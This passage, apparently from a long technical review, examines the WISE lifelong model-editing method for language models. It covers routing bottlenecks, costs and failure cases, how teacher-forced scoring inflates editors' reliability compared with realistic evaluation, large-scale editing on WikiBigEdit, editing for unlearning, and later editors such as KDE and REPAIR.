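With perfect routing, WISE-Retrieve scored almost as high after 3,000 edits as WISE-Merge did after 1,000. Its side memories still held most of the edits, and the losses came largely from choosing the wrong one. By 3,000 edits, it picked the correct side memory only about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues call routing the bottleneck in their conference slides. One reason they give is that all the edits came from ZsRE, so similar questions produced high routing scores in several side memories.

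A rough calculation suggests that sending a query to the wrong memory didn't always count as a failure. If 60% of the edited queries reached the correct memory and scored 0.75 there, they would contribute 0.45 to the total. The actual reliability was 0.61, so the other 40% would have contributed about 0.16, an average score of about 0.4. That is close to the 0.36 that LLaMA scored before editing, so a query sent to the wrong memory may do about as well as one put to the unedited model.

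Adding the loss term that replays past edits raised retrieval accuracy to nearly 88%. Wang and colleagues report that it improved the average of reliability and generalization by 8.39%. The average rose from about 0.60 to 0.65 if that gain is relative, or to 0.68 if it is in percentage points. Both are below the 0.73 that perfect routing would give. Replay requires keeping the old edits, which the basic method doesn't need after training on them.

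### Costs, failures and stated limitations

WISE adds little to a model's running time and memory use. Wang and colleagues timed single queries to LLaMA, with ten trials per setting. WISE-Merge added about 3% to the time regardless of the number of edits. The delay for WISE-Retrieve grew with the number of side memories and reached about 7% after 3,000 edits. WISE-Merge's one extra matrix takes up 0.18 gigabytes, or 0.64% of the model's 28 gigabytes at full precision, though measured graphics memory use rose by 4%.

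Making the edits takes longer. The authors report about four hours for ZsRE and six for the long passages. If those times are for the main runs of 1,000 and 600 edits, each question-answering edit took about 14 seconds and each passage about 36 seconds. They used three A800 processors, but one is enough to reproduce each task.

The paper also lists cases in which WISE failed. One edit was meant to make the model answer "Aki Kaurismäki" (a film director, so another false target) when asked who designed Lahti Town Hall. The model instead produced "Wime Kaurismäki" for both the original question and the reworded one. Partial errors like this make up a large share of the failures, which the authors take as a sign that WISE hadn't trained those edits for long enough.

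Another edit concerned the vocal range of the singer Gemma Bosini. The target was "mezzo-srano", apparently a garbled "mezzo-soprano". The model answered the original question with "Wzo-srano" but got the reworded question exactly right. The authors find this surprising and suggest that changing the wording of the training query might help.

In both cases the answer starts wrongly and then continues correctly. A model continuing from its own "Wime" would be unlikely to produce "Kaurismäki". The pattern is as expected from teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer instead of its own.

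The authors state narrower limitations than these results suggest. They name two technical ones, both about WISE-Retrieve, which falls well short of perfect routing when choosing a side memory and slows down as edits accumulate. They don't list the default version's declining reliability. They also warn that malicious users could edit a model to spread hate. They think WISE gives some protection against this because users can discard a harmful side memory, whereas changes made directly to a model's weights are hard to trace and withdraw. But users can only discard the side memory if they have it as a separate part, and someone who distributes a maliciously edited model has no reason to label it.

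## What later tests and newer editors showed, 2025 to 2026

Most published scores for model editors, including those in the WISE paper, come from tests that give the model a lot of help. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed that help in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Without it, WISE's reliability after a single ZsRE edit to Llama-2-7b-chat fell from 0.999 to 0.139, and its generalization fell from 0.973 to 0.081.

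### Letting the model write its own answer

One of their examples asks who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Under teacher forcing, the tester records each word the edited model produces, then feeds it the correct word before asking for the next. Suppose the model starts with "Beyoncé". The tester replaces this with "BC", and the model continues with "Jean". It then writes "is" instead of "and", the tester corrects it again, and it finishes with "Toby Gad". The tester stops the model after five words, the length of the correct answer, and gives credit for each word that matches. The model scores three out of five, or 0.6. Without these corrections, the same model writes "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong.

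Yang and colleagues call their more realistic test WILD. It puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model write until it produces a stopping signal, such as a line break. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the whole answer is correct. Yang and colleagues also built a data set, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three established question-answering collections, and they edited the model only on questions it had got wrong.

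Some older editors held up much better than WISE. On the same single ZsRE edits, ROME fell from 0.964 to 0.741 and MEMIT from 0.950 to 0.685, while GRACE dropped to 0.033. Each edit in this test starts from a fresh copy of the model, so conflicts between edits can't explain WISE's drop. Across three models and three data sets, WISE's realistic reliability ranged from 0.02 to 0.52. According to the paper's text, both GRACE and WISE score below 5%, but only two of WISE's nine reported scores are that low.

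To find the cause, Yang and colleagues removed the help one piece at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The scores below are for reliability after one edit.

| How the test works | WISE | WISE, instruction before the question | ROME | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, credit per token | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Model writes its own answer, cut to the right length, credit per token | 0.765 | 0.592 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
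| Same answer, but GPT-4o-mini judges it | 0.700 | 0.482 | 0.954 | 0.992 |
| Model must also stop by itself | 0.046 | 0.108 | 0.478 | 0.301 |

Without an instruction, about three quarters of WISE's loss comes in the last row, where the model gave the right answer and then kept writing. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked about April Fools' Day, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" instead of just "April 1st".

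The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as incorrect. That is reasonable for a product but harsh as a test of whether the model has learned the fact. The 0.908 score is clearly too high, and the 0.046 score is probably too low. For a bare question, 0.700 seems the fairest estimate of the share of edits WISE had stored in usable form.

The drop in the instruction column is a more serious problem for WISE than the overlong answers. Adding just "Please answer the question:" and the labels "Q" and "A" cut the judged score from 0.700 to 0.482, even though WISE trains each edit with random prefixes to prevent this kind of failure. The instruction did help the model stop, which is why the last score in that column is higher.

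The model's failure to stop generating text may be easier to fix. Including an end marker after each new answer in training would show the model where to stop. Yang and colleagues also suggest having the model stop when it becomes uncertain about the next token.

### A thousand edits under realistic scoring

The same researchers then made 1,000 edits one after another. These are WISE's scores on Llama-2-7b-chat.

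| Data set | Reliability: teacher forcing | Reliability: realistic | Locality: teacher forcing | Locality: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAEdit | 0.802 | 0.195 | 0.676 | 0.184 |
| ZsRE | 0.756 | 0.215 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CounterFact | 0.797 | 0.296 | 0.340 | 0.522 |

With teacher forcing, the ZsRE reliability of 0.756 is close to the 0.77 that Wang and colleagues reported. The two groups therefore disagree about how to score WISE, not about how it behaves under the original test. Realistic reliability on QAEdit was almost as low after one edit (0.216) as after 1,000, so accumulating edits explains little of that failure. On Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, realistic reliability after 1,000 QAEdit edits was only 0.060 and 0.072, respectively.

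The locality scores support the suspicion that ZsRE is too easy. QAEdit takes its unrelated questions from ZsRE, so only the edits differ, but WISE's locality drops from 1.000 on ZsRE to 0.676 on QAEdit, even with teacher forcing. A likely reason is that QAEdit's edits include real search queries, which resemble the unrelated user questions more closely than ZsRE's formulaic edits do. That would make the edits and the unrelated questions harder to separate by routing score.

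No other editor did well on both measures. FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer on the new answer, had a reliability of 0.531 on QAEdit under realistic evaluation, but a locality of 0.072. GRACE had perfect locality but a reliability of 0.015.

Wang and colleagues distribute WISE through EasyEdit, the toolkit that Yang and colleagues used for their tests. In March 2025, EasyEdit's maintainers added the new evaluation alongside teacher forcing, thanked Yang for contributing it, and wrote that it "better aligns with real-world requirements". This comes close to conceding the criticism, although the WISE paper's scores still come from teacher forcing.

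### Half a million facts

A thousand edits is also few compared with the number of facts that change in the world. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, taken between February and July 2024. They turned the additions and changes into WikiBigEdit, a data set of 506,035 questions with answers. The questions range from general ones, such as which continent Krasnodar is on, to obscure ones, such as who Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor was. The five models they studied could not answer about 82% of them. To test locality, the data set includes questions that resemble the edits in subject and relation but have different answers.

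ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred of the first 10,000 edits to Llama-2-7b. WISE never collapsed and kept learning facts for longer, but its accuracy fell steadily until it was no better than the unedited model's. In the original results, WISE-Merge was already losing reliability between 2,000 and 3,000 ZsRE edits. At that rate, it would have reached the unedited model's score shortly before 6,000 edits.

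Two simpler approaches did better. One was retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model unchanged and stores each question and answer as text. For each new question, a separate program finds the two most similar stored entries and adds them to the prompt. Over the whole data set, accuracy was almost perfect on the original questions, as expected, since they were in the store. It was 79% on rewordings and 66% on questions phrased in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a detective.

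GRACE also looks up stored edits, but it uses the edited model's own activations as keys. Thede and colleagues instead used a model built to compare the meanings of sentences, which probably explains much of the difference in generalization. Retrieval made response times up to twice as long. It also helped little with questions that combine two edited facts, such as who manufactures the product that podcasts are named after, because it found both necessary facts in only about 10% of cases.

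The other approach was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights frozen. Plain LoRA worked for roughly the first 100,000 updates, and then the model began to forget. When the researchers blended each new set of matrices into the previous one, giving the new set a weight of 0.25, the model kept learning facts through all eight batches, without the extra response time of retrieval.

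The comparison favors LoRA in one respect, because LoRA trained on about 27,000 to 122,000 facts at a time and went through each batch ten times, whereas WISE is designed to handle errors as they arrive. The result therefore doesn't show that LoRA would be better at correcting single mistakes. But someone who updates a model every few weeks doesn't need to do it one fact at a time, and for that person the simpler methods look better.

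### Using WISE to remove knowledge

Unlearning means making a model forget something, such as personal data that someone has asked a company to erase. An editor can attempt this by replacing the answer with a refusal. Two 2025 papers tried this with WISE and reached opposite conclusions. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues) calls WISE a strong baseline, though its lead author, Zexi Li, also co-wrote the WISE paper. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal) found that WISE made the model forget almost nothing.

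Both used versions of Llama-2-7B and measured forgetting with ROUGE, which compares the wording of the model's answer with that of the original answer. A low score is good for facts the model should forget and bad for facts it should keep.

| | Li and colleagues | Hossain and Kagal |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to forget | 40 real-world facts from the original training | a tenth of a benchmark about fictitious authors, learned through fine-tuning |
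| New answer | a refusal | "dummy", a false answer or a polite evasion |
| ROUGE after editing, facts to forget | 0.28 (0.82 before) | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| ROUGE after editing, facts to keep | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The kind of knowledge accounts for part of the gap. When Li and colleagues tried WISE on 20 facts that Llama-2 had learned through fine-tuning, ROUGE fell only from 1.00 to 0.68. Their claim that WISE performs well in all settings is somewhat too broad. On Mistral-7B, it scored only 0.13 on the real-world facts to keep, so most of the knowledge that should have survived was lost too.

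Hossain and Kagal give a different explanation, that text generation uses the main memory while edits sit in the side memory, so generated text never contains the edits. This can't be true of WISE in general, because nothing in its routing reserves the main memory for generation. When Yang and colleagues had edited models write their own answers, a judge gave WISE 0.700 as long as the answers were cut to length. Li and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the refusals that edited models wrote, and WISE came first for trustworthiness.

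A fault in how Hossain and Kagal generated text seems more likely. They made three sets of edits, one for each kind of new answer, and WISE's ROUGE on the facts meant to stay unchanged was 0.982 each time. Yet the model's probability for the correct answers on those facts varied between 0.80 and 0.95, so the edits apparently affected the probabilities but not the generated text. Hossain and Kagal checked their installation by repeating the ZsRE test and got 0.81/0.76/1.00, slightly better than the original result. But EasyEdit's standard scores use teacher forcing, so this check wouldn't have caught a problem with generation.

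Even by that lenient standard, WISE's reliability on their edits was 0.88 for evasions, 0.61 for false answers and only 0.10 for "dummy". The 0.61 may also be inflated, because the false answers share a sentence pattern with the true ones and an unedited model would get credit for the shared words.

Even a successful edit of this kind only hides the fact, because the old answer is still in the main memory. Anyone who has the model's files can recover it by deleting the side memory, and sometimes rewording the question is enough. In Li and colleagues' test on real-world facts, rephrasing the questions raised ROUGE from 0.28 to 0.46. AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that restricts its changes to directions meant to leave other knowledge alone, did better, at 0.08 on the original questions and 0.14 on the rephrased ones. WISE might be adequate for keeping a fact out of a chatbot's usual answers,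 but it doesn't erase personal data from a model that others can download.

### Newer editors

Several later methods keep WISE's side memory and try to stop new edits from damaging old ones. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) began *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* by measuring this damage. They tested WISE's first 50 edits immediately and again after 3,000 edits. Reliability on those 50 had fallen by an average of 36% and generalization by 33%.

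Their editor, KDE, also copies one value matrix and uses nearly the same routing rule as WISE. In place of shards and merging, it restricts the direction of each change. Let a be the activations for an old edit, so that the side memory's output is a·W′. A training step that changes W′ by a matrix G changes that output by a·G. KDE keeps a matrix C whose columns are the main directions of all past edits' activations, and before each step it computes

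G ← G − CCᵀG

If a lies entirely within the stored directions, then a·CCᵀ = a, and the change in the old output is a·G − a·G = 0. KDE stores only the strongest directions for each edit, so the old output still changes slightly. KDE also can't store more directions than the value matrix has inputs, which limits the room for new edits. LLaMA-2-7B's value matrix has 11,008 inputs, so after 5,000 edits, the longest sequence the paper mentions, KDE can have stored at most about 2.2 directions per edit on average.

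KDE's other change is to train with the routing loss only during the early edits, and later on the answers alone. When Xu and colleagues kept the routing loss on throughout, scores after 2,000 ZsRE edits were 0.70/0.63/0.79. Without it they were 0.93/0.81/0.89. Even locality improved, whereas it got worse when Wang and colleagues removed this loss from WISE.

| Test | WISE | KDE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 ZsRE edits | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.86 / 0.94 |
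| GPT-J-6B, 1,000 ZsRE edits | 0.70 / 0.64 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.79 / 1.00 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 600 long passages: perplexity, locality | 3.12, 0.99 | 1.44, 0.91 |

KDE is clearly better at holding edits, though its locality on LLaMA is somewhat lower. But these question-answering scores probably rely on teacher forcing. Xu and colleagues give the same LLaMA scores for WISE as the original paper does. They also illustrate interference between edits with the answer "Smithan River", a blend of "Swan River" and "Smith River". Teacher forcing would produce this blend if the model began with "Smith" and the tester replaced it with the first part of "Swan" before the model continued. The example is also odd because the second edit rewords the first edit's question and gives it a different answer, so an editor that generalizes well should switch to "Smith River".

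REPAIR also builds on WISE, and *HoReN* describes its three additions. Before writing edits, REPAIR groups similar ones and makes their internal representations more alike. After every batch of edits, it checks each shard's accuracy and retrains the worst shard on the errors collected so far. When it merges shards, it gives more weight to those with lower training loss. The accuracy check is useful because WISE never checks whether its earlier edits still work. None of the three additions teaches a model when to stop generating text.

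In newer comparisons, WISE still loses reliability but keeps its locality. *LadderEdit* (2026), which introduces an editor that compresses what it stores for each edit, reports WISE scores of 0.66/0.64/1.00 after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B and 0.55/0.52/1.00 after 2,000. *MEMOIR*'s reliability of 0.92 after 7,000 edits is far higher, although differences between the tests could explain some of the gap.

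Editing has also become faster. UltraEdit, an editor from June 2025, updates its statistics about the model's activations as edits arrive. According to EasyEdit's release notes, it can make 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes. WISE takes roughly 14 seconds per question-answering edit, so the same number of edits would take more than three days.

Papers on new editors have also started to use realistic scoring. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* trains a model to favor one answer over another. It compares its editor with WISE, GRACE and others, both under teacher forcing and on answers the models write themselves. An appendix adds a model as judge, because string matching can miss correct answers that are worded differently.
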